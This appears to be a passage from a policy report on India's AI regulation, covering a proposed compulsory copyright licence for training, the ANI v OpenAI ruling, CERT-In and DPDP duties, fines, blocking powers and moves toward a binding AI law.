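The figures in this example are all assumed. Suppose a foreign developer earns 10 billion dollars a year worldwide from its AI systems, including 300 million from India, and the rate is 1 per cent. Also suppose that collection costs take a tenth of the money, half of the rest goes to written works, and 3 million registered writers share that half equally.

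- **Royalty:** 1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year
- **After collection costs:** $100 million × 0.9 = $90 million
- **For written works:** $90 million × 0.5 = $45 million
- **For each writer:** $45 million ÷ 3 million = $15 a year

The developer would pay a third of its Indian revenue. If the rate applied only to Indian revenue, the developer would owe 3 million dollars, and each writer would receive 45 cents. The choice between global and Indian revenue therefore matters far more for a foreign company than whether the rate is 1 or 2 per cent. If ten developers of the same size paid on their global revenue, each writer would receive 150 dollars a year, which would be useful to many Indian writers but not enough to live on.

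### The case for the scheme

Under the licence, owners would be paid and developers would know what they owe. A developer would make one payment, and no owner could sue over training on lawfully accessed works. Without the licence, a company that wants to train lawfully on Indian books, songs and newspapers might have to find and negotiate with an enormous number of owners, and any owner it missed could still sue.

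Small creators and small developers have the most to gain from a compulsory scheme. A Tamil poet cannot negotiate with OpenAI the way a large newspaper group can. BestMediaInfo reports that the committee rejected the broad exception technology companies wanted, because it would leave creators, especially smaller ones, with little control or compensation. The licence would also let an Indian start-up use the same works on the same terms as Google, which could otherwise outbid it. Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, describes the scheme's two aims as compensating creators and giving start-ups a level playing field.

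The committee's argument about control is less convincing, because its scheme takes away copyright owners' right to refuse the use of their work for training. The scheme does more to get small creators paid than to give them control.

### The case against it

Nasscom, the main trade body of India's technology industry, dissented. It wanted a text and data mining exception that would let developers train on lawfully accessed works for free unless the owners opted out. This proposal is close to the European rule, which suggests that Indian technology companies do not always prefer American law to European law.

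*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, contains the most detailed criticism of the cost. The centre points out that developers would have to pay even if they earned very little or were making a loss. It also argues that a charge on global revenue would be disproportionate, since a company's worldwide revenue has no rational connection with the harm to copyright owners. It says companies would respond by training elsewhere and might leave Indian material out of their datasets.

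Supporters could reply that a developer earns money worldwide from the Indian works used to train its model. This justifies counting some foreign revenue, but not all of it at the full rate, because the model also learned from works from other countries. A fairer formula would scale the charge to the share of Indian works in the training data. This would require developers to disclose their training data in much more detail, and the centre already considers it impracticable to separate copyrighted works from the rest of a dataset.

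Some critics object to creators losing control of their work, which a higher royalty would not fix. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that the scheme would force creators to take part in AI training. It also thinks the scheme ignores open-source licences. "Share-alike" licences let anyone reuse code on condition that they share their own versions on the same terms. A compulsory licence would let a company train a proprietary model on that code for a fee the programmers never asked for.

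The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation suggests letting copyright owners opt out of the licence. It expects fewer owners to opt out than in Europe, because doing so would mean giving up royalties. This seems a sensible compromise, since owners with strong objections could keep their works out and most others would have a reason to stay in. The centre warns that without an opt-out, more owners may put their work behind paywalls, which would also keep the public from reading it.

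The treatment of past training is harder to defend. The lawful-access requirement would apply only to future training, but the licence would also cover past training. The centre argues that a company that had trained on pirated books could therefore pay the royalty and escape liability. The working paper, however, leaves the question of past access to the courts. Developers also object to the retroactive licence because they would have to pay for training that may have been legal at the time.

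Other critics question the legal basis. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, argues that the committee designed a remedy without first establishing that training violates anyone's rights. Scaria (2026) raises a similar doubt in the title *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), published by the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, expects needless litigation and questions the committee's eagerness to reward an intermediary instead of authors. Parliament could create a right to payment even if training is currently legal, but these objections weaken the claim that developers already owe the money. An Indian judge gave developers further support in July 2026.

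### ANI v OpenAI

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 and asked for an interim order to stop it from storing or using ANI's articles. Justice Amit Bansal refused the order on 24 July 2026. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright.

The judge relied on section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which permits "fair dealing" with a work for "private or personal use, including research". According to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news to train*, the judge reasoned that OpenAI uses the scraped data privately and gives the public no access to it. He also found that the answers ChatGPT produces when it looks up articles were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, and that ANI had not shown that the model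 had memorised them.

He was also concerned about how an injunction would affect Indian developers and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, quotes him as writing that it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. This is a good argument against making developers negotiate with every owner, but it doesn't apply to the committee's proposal, under which they would need only one licence.

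The ruling is provisional, and both sides have challenged it. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reported in September that ANI had appealed to a two-judge bench. OpenAI had won but contested one finding in a filing on 21 November. The court scheduled a hearing for 5 December 2026.

One issue in ANI's appeal is whether commercial training can count as private use or research. American fair use is open-ended, but Indian fair dealing covers only the purposes listed in the statute, and ANI argues that these do not include large-scale commercial exploitation. Before the ruling, the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation had suggested that copying a textbook to learn a skill does not become unlawful because the learner later earns money from that skill. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the student does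 not copy millions of textbooks or sell a service that competes with their authors. ANI's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "private or personal".

OpenAI's challenge concerns whether Indian copyright law covers training abroad. Justice Bansal held that the law applied because OpenAI had accessed the articles from India. OpenAI replies that accessing content does not infringe copyright and that all the training happened outside India, according to *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. ANI says that training begins with taking its articles from a website in India.

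If ANI won on fair dealing and OpenAI won on territory, only companies that train in India would need permission. India's own developers would be worse off than OpenAI, and foreign companies would have a reason to avoid training in Indian data centres. If ANI won on both points, developers everywhere would risk liability when they copied Indian websites, and many might come to prefer the committee's licence to that risk. The bench could also leave both questions for the trial, since it is reviewing only an interim order.

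For now, Indian law on training is closer to the American result than to the committee's proposal. The government could change that by amending the Copyright Act, but it had planned to do so only after a second working paper, on whether AI-made works can have copyright and who their author is. Committee members expected to finish that paper by February 2026, but it was still not ready on 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The delay may have little to do with the licence, which is not the second paper's subject. However, the July ruling has made the licence less urgent for developers.

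### Could other countries copy the scheme?

*India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, describes India's proposal as probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay copyright owners for AI training. Other governments are looking for a model. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would make developers pay for copyrighted works. Australia's government ruled out a free text and data mining exception in October 2025 and asked experts to consider paid collective licensing. Such governments could borrow India's proposed single collecting body and the rule that developers start paying only once they earn revenue.

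Countries could not all adopt the charge on global revenue. If twenty countries each took 1 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue, they would together take a fifth of it, whereas charges of 1 per cent on the revenue earned within each country could never total more than 1 per cent. Many European countries already charge domestic sales in this way. They add a small levy to the price of devices used to copy music and films, wherever the devices were made, and collecting societies distribute the money.

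India could likewise charge companies for selling AI services in India instead of for copying works during training. This would answer OpenAI's argument about territory and remove the incentive to train abroad. But it would raise much less money, and India would still need enough bargaining power to make foreign companies pay.

International copyright law is another obstacle. The Berne Convention, which India and most other countries have joined, lets a state limit the right to copy only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author. Copyright owners who already sell licences to AI companies could argue that a compulsory licence takes over their market. Payment makes the harm to authors easier to justify. However, the convention also forbids states from making copyright depend on formalities, and owners could argue that the registration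 requirement does this.

The July ruling could have more influence abroad than the working paper, because foreign courts can cite it without waiting for legislation. Its influence would depend on the wording of each country's law. Canada's Supreme Court has long interpreted "research" to include research for profit, so a Canadian judge could find Justice Bansal's reasoning useful. Britain's fair dealing exception for research covers only non-commercial purposes, so the ruling would be of little help to OpenAI there.

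## Conditions for offering an AI model in India

A foreign AI developer can launch a chatbot in India without a licence, registration or safety test, since the government soon dropped its 2024 request that developers seek permission for untested models. The rules that apply come from laws on online content, cybersecurity and personal data, and some have yet to take effect.

Suppose the developer from the royalty example launches a general-purpose chatbot in India in December 2026. The developer has annual revenue of 10 billion dollars, 300 million of it from India. The chatbot answers questions, writes code, and makes images and short videos, and anyone over thirteen can open an account.

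### Synthetic images and video

Most of the company's duties on the first day come from the image and video features. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) records that MeitY amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026 to deal with AI-generated and manipulated content. The changes took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. Routine editing, such as colour correction, does not count.

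The company must put a prominent label on such material. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata identifying the tool that made the material, and it may not let users remove the label or the metadata. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover a tenth of the image, but the ministry dropped that requirement.

The company must also use technical measures to stop people from making unlawful material, such as child abuse imagery, non-consensual sexual images, forged documents, and deceptive depictions of real people. The list also includes material about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition. This is the closest the IT Rules come to addressing a model's dangerous capabilities, but the coverage is narrow. The definition includes a realistic video of someone assembling a bomb but not written instructions for the same bomb, and the list does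 not mention pathogens or malware. General criminal law may still apply to the written instructions.

A platform must remove unlawful content within three hours after a court or the government notifies it, down from 36. The limit is two hours for complaints about intimate images. These deadlines make sense for posts on a social network, but a chatbot's answer usually exists only in one person's conversation, so there is nothing public to take down unless the user shares it. Deleting one image also does not stop the model from making a similar one for another user.

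The company may not even be an "intermediary", the only kind of business these rules bind. The Information Technology Act defines an intermediary as someone who handles electronic records on behalf of another person, and the *India AI Governance Guidelines* acknowledge that this definition fits poorly with systems that generate content themselves. The amended rules are written as if whoever offers a tool for making synthetic content is an intermediary. A company that breaks the rules can lose the immunity that intermediaries have for their users' content. This is a serious threat to YouTube or Instagram, but less so to a chatbot developer, which may never have had immunity for what its own model produced.

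### CERT-In's audit guidelines

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines on AI security audits on 4 November 2026. They cover government bodies and private companies in every sector. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), organisations must:

- classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk
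- audit it across nine domains, including data quality, model risk, bias and explainability
- report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours
- keep logs for 180 days, with synchronised clocks across all components.

Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) pointed out that the document does not say which legal provision its "must" rests on, when it applies or what happens to an organisation that ignores it. The document is firm, however, that start-ups get no relief from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems.

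The incident reporting requirement has a firmer legal basis than the rest. In 2022 CERT-In issued binding directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act that already set the six-hour reporting deadline and require companies to keep logs for 180 days. The incidents they list include attacks on AI systems, and CERT-In applies them to foreign companies with Indian users. If hackers broke into the chatbot's servers, the company would have to report it whatever the status of the new guidelines. It is less clear whether the company would have to report an AI agent that deleted a customer's files by mistake, with no attacker involved.

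The risk tiers depend on how severe an incident could be, how autonomously the system makes decisions, how sensitive and exposed the data is, and whether the damage is reversible. Autonomy and reversibility also matter to people who worry about losing control of AI, so these criteria reach beyond data protection. But they rate a system in the setting where it is used, so the same model could be low risk in a travel agency and critical in a power company. The tiers do not measure what the model could do in the hands of a malicious user.

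One requirement could affect frontier developers through their Indian customers. According to Business Standard, these customers must be able to trace what a model was trained on, how it is set up, which prompts it receives and how the system has changed, and an outsider must be able to check all of this. An Indian bank that rents a model over the internet can trace its own prompts but not the developer's training data. If CERT-In enforced the requirement, Indian customers would have to ask developers for records that developers normally keep secret. More likely, customers would document what they could and auditors would accept it.

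CERT-In has taken the hacking abilities of frontier models seriously, but has responded mainly by advising potential victims. Its blueprint of May 2026 recommends continuous monitoring and fast repair of known flaws, although no statutory rule-making power backs it, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint*. In June it issued *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026) for equipment manufacturers and technology providers. Both are sensible responses to models that find software flaws quickly, but neither requires the developer of such a model to test it before selling it.

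*CERT-In AI War Room* (Raj, 2026) reported in July that CERT-In had also set up a unit to examine the weaknesses of advanced foreign models. No Indian law requires a developer to hand over a model for this purpose before release. However, section 70B lets CERT-In demand information from any company for its work, which includes forecasting cyber incidents. CERT-In could arguably use this power to ask the chatbot company for the results of the company's own hacking tests. CERT-In does not appear to have tried this, and a company could object that a model's general abilities are too remote from any incident.

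### User conversations from May 2027

Until 13 May 2027, the company has few duties regarding ordinary conversations. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act and the rules under it protect only sensitive data, such as passwords, health records and financial details.

After that date, it must treat each use of a conversation separately. It can probably answer a question without asking for consent, because the user has volunteered the data for that purpose. It will need consent to train on the conversation, as Meera's case showed, and probably also to build an advertising profile from it. *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* (Kulasri, 2025) explains that the notice must make sense without reference to other documents and must itemise the data and the purposes, so a link to thirty pages of terms is not enough. But a chatbot company cannot know in advance what people will type, and it is unclear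 whether "your messages and files" would count as itemising the data.

The DPDP Rules also require every data fiduciary to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, so that they are available for purposes such as state security, and then to erase them unless another law requires longer storage (SGCMS's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDPA) Rules, 2025* (2025) summarises the provision). A chatbot that deletes temporary conversations after thirty days would seem to break this rule. Although odd in a privacy law, the requirement could help investigators work out how someone had used a chatbot to plan an attack, but it also means that companies must keep everyone else's questions for at least a year.

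If personal data leaks, the company must tell the Data Protection Board and every affected user without delay, however small the risk, and send the Board a full account within 72 hours. The GDPR also has a 72-hour limit, but companies don't have to report breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk, and they need to tell users only if the risk is high. India gives companies longer to respond to people who want to see, correct or erase their data: up to ninety days, according to the Press Information Bureau, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month.

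The company can keep processing Indian conversations on servers abroad. Companies are generally free to transfer data, but under the Rules, anyone who makes personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies must meet requirements that the Indian government sets by order. An American developer could then receive an American warrant for an Indian user's chats and an Indian order not to hand them over. Developers already face similar conflicts between American and European law.

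All of these duties depend on whose data the company holds, so they apply equally to a weak chatbot and a frontier model. They would not change if a model gained a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen.

### Users under eighteen

India's data protection law treats everyone under eighteen as a child. Under the GDPR, people can consent to an online service for themselves at sixteen, and member states may lower that age to thirteen. The American children's privacy law covers only children under thirteen. A seventeen-year-old in Delhi will therefore need a parent's permission to use a chatbot that a seventeen-year-old in Paris or Chicago can use without it.

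If a fifteen-year-old girl tries to open an account and gives her real age, the company must get a parent to identify herself and check that this person is an identifiable adult before it processes the girl's data. The company can use reliable details it already holds, if the parent is a customer, or details the parent supplies, for example through a token from a Digital Locker provider, part of India's system for storing official documents online. The check proves that an adult has agreed, but not that the adult is the girl's parent.

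The Rules give much less guidance on children who claim to be adults. They exempt the processing needed to confirm that a user is not a child, which suggests that the government expects some age checks, but they do not prescribe a method. The company could bar minors, as many services will be tempted to do, but more than 400 million Indians are under eighteen, and many of them would lie about their age.

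Even with a parent's permission, companies may not track children, monitor their behaviour, aim targeted advertising at them, or process their data in ways likely to harm their well-being. When a chatbot remembers months of a teenager's conversations and adapts to her moods, that looks a lot like behavioural monitoring. Schools have an exemption for educational activities, but it does not cover a company that sells a homework assistant directly to pupils.

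Another exemption covers keeping harmful information away from children. It should apply to a filter that blocks advice on self-harm. It is less clear whether it applies to software that reads a child's conversations over several weeks for signs that she is suicidal, which a careful developer might want to use.

Under section 9(5) of the Act, in the India Code text, the government can lower the age at which the rules on parental consent and monitoring stop applying to a company if it is satisfied that the company processes children's data in a "verifiably safe" manner. A chatbot developer has a strong commercial reason to seek this. Before agreeing, the ministry could ask for evidence about how the model behaves with teenagers, although the statutory condition concerns the safety of data processing rather than of the model. This would be a kind of product testing for harm to young users,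 but not for catastrophic misuse.

### If the government designates the company

The government may designate the company a significant data fiduciary by notification. The statutory factors include the volume and sensitivity of the data, the risk to people's rights, and the possible effects on India's sovereignty and integrity, electoral democracy, state security and public order. A chatbot with tens of millions of Indian users, many of whom discuss their health or politics with it, would be an obvious candidate. The list is also open-ended. The text in Indian Kanoon's *Section 10 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) lets the government consider such "relevant factors as it may determine". It could therefore take a model's capabilities into account when deciding whom to designate, though the resulting duties would still be about personal data.

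The company would have to appoint an independent auditor and a data protection officer based in India who answers to its board of directors. Every twelve months it would carry out an impact assessment and an audit, and report the significant findings to the Data Protection Board. Under the Act, the impact assessment describes people's rights and the purposes of the processing, and assesses the risks to those rights. An assessor would therefore check whether the chatbot might repeat a user's phone number to a stranger, but would have no reason to check whether it could help that stranger break into a bank.

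The company would also have to check that its technical measures, including algorithmic software, are not likely to endanger the rights of data principals. Kulasri reads this as extending governance to the "integrity and fairness" of companies' machine learning systems. That reading may be too broad, because the provision concerns software that a company uses to host, display, store or share personal data, and the rights in question may be only those the Act grants, such as access and erasure. If so, a model could give women worse career advice than it gives men and still comply. The Board could adopt Kulasri's broader reading, which would give it modest power over bias but none over cyberattacks or biological weapons.

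Designation as a significant data fiduciary would matter most to a frontier developer because of data localisation. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) let the government, on a committee's advice, specify categories of personal data that these fiduciaries may not transfer out of India, and the restriction also covers traffic data about the movement of that data. If the government chose health data, the company could not easily separate it from everything else, because people mention their illnesses in the middle of requests for recipes or travel plans. The company would probably end up keeping all Indian conversations in the country.

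To answer a question about someone's diabetes without sending it abroad, the company would have to run the model in India, not just store data there. That would mean placing a copy of the model's weights (its trained parameters) on Indian servers. Large developers already run models in many countries, and new Indian data centres would make this easier, but each additional site is another place from which someone could steal the weights. A rule meant to protect personal data could therefore affect the security of frontier models, and the DPDP Rules do not require anyone to consider that effect.

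Some sectors already have stricter rules, which the Act leaves in place. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. A company whose chatbot let people pay for their shopping inside a conversation would have to design its systems to meet that requirement or leave the payment to an Indian partner.

### Selling to telecom operators and banks

If the company sells its model to Indian businesses as well as offering it to the public, sector regulators' requirements will apply to it indirectly, through its contracts with those businesses.

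On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines for licensed telecom companies and other authorised network operators that use or plan to use AI. The draft would require each operator to have a board-approved AI policy and a safety committee led by a senior executive. A designated officer would have to approve every AI system before use, after validation and an impact assessment, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). India's general AI policy avoids requiring approval before deployment. The draft would require it, but each operator would approve its own systems.

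Telecom operators would sort AI systems into three risk levels, so two systems built on the same frontier model could be rated differently. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, suggests that software managing network traffic could count as high-risk, because a wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine customer queries might rank lower.

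Under TRAI's draft, operators would record all AI incidents and report the critical and high-severity ones to TRAI. TRAI has not yet defined those categories or set deadlines, as Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* noted, so it is unclear how demanding the duty would be. Comments were due by 27 November, but TRAI has since posted an extension letter and lists the consultation as open. The draft is not binding and sets no date for a decision.

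Its most useful feature is that operators would be responsible for the results of AI they buy as well as AI they build. Reliance Jio could not blame a foreign developer for an outage, so it would want test results, warranties and prompt warnings of faults before signing a contract. A large operator can insist on these, but a small one probably could not get them from a frontier laboratory.

Financial regulators already impose binding duties of this kind. Since 2025, the securities regulator has held the firms it supervises solely responsible for the security of investors' data and for the output of any AI tools they use, whether they built or bought the tools. The Reserve Bank's 2023 outsourcing rules require banks to secure the right to audit their technology suppliers and to be told quickly about cyber incidents. Chambers describes similar contractual requirements in telecoms and insurance,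 including limits on subcontracting.

If an Indian bank built its loan service on a foreign company's model, the company would probably have to accept audits and report breaches to the bank. Banks have a strong incentive to comply with these rules because they can lose their licences. But the rules protect the bank and its customers, so a bank's auditor has little reason to check whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

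### The maximum fines

The Data Protection Board can fine a company for a breach it finds significant, after weighing how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, any gain the company made and what the company did to limit the harm. The Board can also accept a voluntary undertaking from the company, which ends the proceedings unless the company breaks it.

At an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar, India's highest fine is about 28 million dollars. The GDPR's highest fine for this company would be 400 million dollars, about fourteen times as much. But the two laws do not apply their highest fines to the same conduct, so comparing the fines breach by breach is more informative.

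| Breach | Maximum in India | Maximum under the GDPR for this company |
|---|---|---|
| **Processing without a valid ground, such as training on chats without consent** | 50 crore rupees ($5.6 million) | 4% of turnover ($400 million) |
| **Inadequate security** | 250 crore rupees ($27.8 million) | 2% ($200 million), or 4% if it also breaches the law's basic principles |
| **Failing to report a data breach** | 200 crore rupees ($22.2 million) | 2% ($200 million) |
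| **Ignoring the rules on parental consent** | 200 crore rupees ($22.2 million) | 2% ($200 million) |
| **Skipping a required impact assessment** | 150 crore rupees ($16.7 million), for significant data fiduciaries | 2% ($200 million) |

The gap between Indian and European fines is widest for the breach that matters most to AI developers, training on people's data without consent. If the company trained on Indian conversations this way, it would risk a fine of about 0.06 per cent of its annual revenue, and the European maximum would be some seventy times higher. A company that thought the data valuable might decide to pay the fine. Fines for separate breaches can add up, so if poor security led to a leak that the company then concealed, it could be fined 450 crore rupees, which is still only half a per cent of its turnover.

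India's maximum penalty is higher than Europe's for any company with a worldwide turnover below roughly 700 million dollars. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* notes that the Act covers companies of every size. Unless the government exempts it, an Indian start-up therefore has more reason to fear the maximum penalty than OpenAI or Google does.

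### Blocking

The government's power to cut a company off from its Indian users is a much stronger sanction. Under section 37 of the DPDP Act, which takes effect in May 2027, the process would run as follows:

1. The Board fines the company on at least two occasions.
2. It refers the case to the central government and advises blocking in the interests of the general public.
3. The government gives the company a hearing.
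4. If satisfied that blocking is necessary or expedient, it orders internet providers and other intermediaries to block the service, with written reasons.

For the company in the example, a block would put 300 million dollars of revenue a year at risk, more than ten times the highest fine. The company would also lose users to competitors, and some of them would not come back. Because two fines of any size are enough to start the blocking process, even a small fine could worry a large developer.

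Section 69A of the Information Technology Act already lets the government block online services without waiting for the Board, for reasons that include state security, public order and the defence of India. The government can act at once in an emergency, and the proceedings are confidential. In June 2020 it used this power to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had around 200 million users in India and has not returned.

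Section 69A is also the only Indian power in this area that ministers could plausibly use against a model because of its capabilities. If they believed that a chatbot was helping people attack the electricity grid, they could block it on security grounds that day. But people could get around the block with a virtual private network, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep running. Blocking a popular American chatbot would also anger its users and disable Indian software built on it, which makes the threat less credible except in an emergency.

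Europe has comparable powers. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and the AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission should know a good deal about a model before considering such a step, because the developer has to supply evaluations and incident reports. An Indian minister would rely on news reports, intelligence, CERT-In's own tests and whatever the company chose to share.

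### Gaps compared with the EU's duties

Set against the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, Indian rules come closest on incidents and furthest from them on testing.

| EU duty | Nearest Indian rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep technical documentation of the model** | CERT-In's guideline on tracing data and system changes | A clear legal basis, and a regulator entitled to receive the documents |
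| **Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing** | TRAI's draft, which would make operators validate the systems they use | Any duty on the developer |
| **Assess and reduce systemic risks** | Yearly impact assessments by significant data fiduciaries | Everything except risks to personal data |
| **Report serious incidents** | Reports to CERT-In within six hours, and to the Data Protection Board from May 2027 | Harm the model causes without a security incident or a data breach |
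| **Protect the model against theft** | Security safeguards for personal data | Any specific duty to protect the weights |

India's incident-reporting rules can be stricter or looser than the EU's, depending on the incident. If hackers stole a model's weights from a server in India, the developer would have six hours to tell CERT-In, whereas the EU's voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a user got a chatbot to help him shut down a city's water supply, the water company would have to report the attack to CERT-In, but the developer would have no clear duty to report anything, even though it could see from its logs how the model had helped and whether other users were trying the same thing. In Europe, the developer would have to tell the AI Office.

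These gaps are smaller in practice for a developer that also sells in Europe, because it has to evaluate its model and secure the weights anyway, and Indian users benefit from any safeguards it applies worldwide. But India has no right to see the evaluation results. It also cannot make the developer test for problems that European regulators may overlook, such as safeguards that work in English but fail in Tamil or in a mixture of Hindi and English. Requiring developers to give the Indian government the same documents they give the AI Office would close much of the gap with little extra work for them. This rule would not affect developers that stay out of the European market, so India would need its own testing requirements for them.

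## Whether India will pass a binding AI law

India would need new legislation to make developers test their models or hand over the results, because no existing law clearly gives a regulator that power. The government had long said existing law was enough. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said a law was now warranted and promised a consultation paper within a month, but the paper had not appeared by 6 December.

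### From the 2024 advisory to the statement of December 2025

India's first attempt to control the release of AI models lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable models to Indian users, and to label the output as possibly wrong. A week earlier a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had accused Google of breaking Indian law because of how its Gemini chatbot answered when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. With a general election weeks away, the ministry was concerned about what chatbots told voters rather than about dangerous capabilities.

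The advisory did not specify which tests would satisfy the ministry or how long permission would take. Start-up founders and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar replied that the ministry had meant the advisory only for large platforms. On 15 March MeitY issued a second advisory, which kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission requirement. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* credits the second advisory with easing concerns about over-regulation.

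*India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, November 2024) examined what government, industry and civil society thought about new AI rules. Two weeks later, a member of the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, asked Vaishnaw whether the government was planning an AI law. In his written answer, *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2024), he neither promised a law nor ruled one out. He cited the IT Rules and the DPDP Act, and said that an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser was working on an "India-specific regulatory AI framework".

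That group's subcommittee wrote the draft report of January 2025. MeitY gave the public until 27 January to comment and then added a month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation on report* (2025). The drafters already favoured a techno-legal approach, in which technology would track each company's obligations and liabilities and so encourage companies to regulate themselves, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI governance guidelines*. The government was now considering self-regulation, ten months after demanding that companies seek its permission.

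The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 kept this approach, concluding that a separate law was not needed "at this stage". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) notes that the guidelines also recommended reviewing existing law for gaps, including on liability, copyright and the misuse of generative AI. India could therefore legislate later without contradicting them.

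On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told Parliament that India did not yet need a "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that covers every sector (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). His answer made a committee's advice the government's stated position. He added that India's AI governance guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

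### How the position changed in 2026

The first sign of a change came in April, about two weeks after the government set up AIGEG, the group that coordinates AI policy across ministries. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that AIGEG planned to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models.

In June Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that India's information technology law long predated the recent AI boom and that the country might need a new framework. In *Government will bring risk framework and new law for AI companies*, a 23 June report in Business Standard's Hindi edition, Anshu (2026) wrote that a bill could reach Parliament before the end of the year. The bill would let the central government hold companies to account when their AI tools broke the rules.

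S. Krishnan, the head of MeitY, was more explicit on 3 July, saying "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said his officials could prepare a draft, but he would not predict when a law might follow. On 9 July he announced that drafting and talks with interested groups would begin. By 19 July he described the aim as a "well-calibrated set of rules" and warned that the work would "take some time", Prokerala reported.

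Vaishnaw's announcement on 8 October was therefore less sudden than it seemed. He said at the launch of a World Bank report that he would ask the ministry for a consultation paper on regulation, and that safety was "the most important point". The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists the other subjects as deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and the inclusion of every part of society.

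He repeated that a law alone could not regulate AI, and said that industry had to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) quotes him as saying industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations". He could have meant that companies would do most of the work of complying with binding rules, or that they would largely write their own rules.

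On 23 October he went further and told the NDTV World Summit that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had spoken mainly of regulations and a framework, which the government can sometimes create without Parliament. He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and urged the three or four leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. But he proposed no specific duties and gave no date for the consultation paper beyond the "coming weeks", according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

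The original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the timing to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* (2026) reported that India's central bank was already setting up a committee, Q-SAFE, in response to such concerns, to examine the protection of financial transactions.

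The joint statement came four weeks after MeitY missed a deadline, so it cannot explain the delay, though the ministry may have had other models in mind. If the ministry's explanation is sincere, the paper probably deals with what advanced models can do, since new models would hardly require rewriting a paper about labels on fake videos. But new models appear every few weeks, so a ministry that is late for ordinary reasons could always cite one.

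### Why the government changed its mind

Vaishnaw did not say on 23 October what had prompted the change. The clearest reason officials have given is that existing law is no longer enough. For example, when asked in Parliament on 29 July whether chatbots count as intermediaries under the Information Technology Act, the government replied that it depends on the nature of the service and what it does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A chatbot company cannot tell from this answer whether it has an intermediary's immunity. This gap is a good reason to legislate, but it does little to explain the timing, because the guidelines had acknowledged the same problem in November 2025, when the government still thought it could manage without a law.

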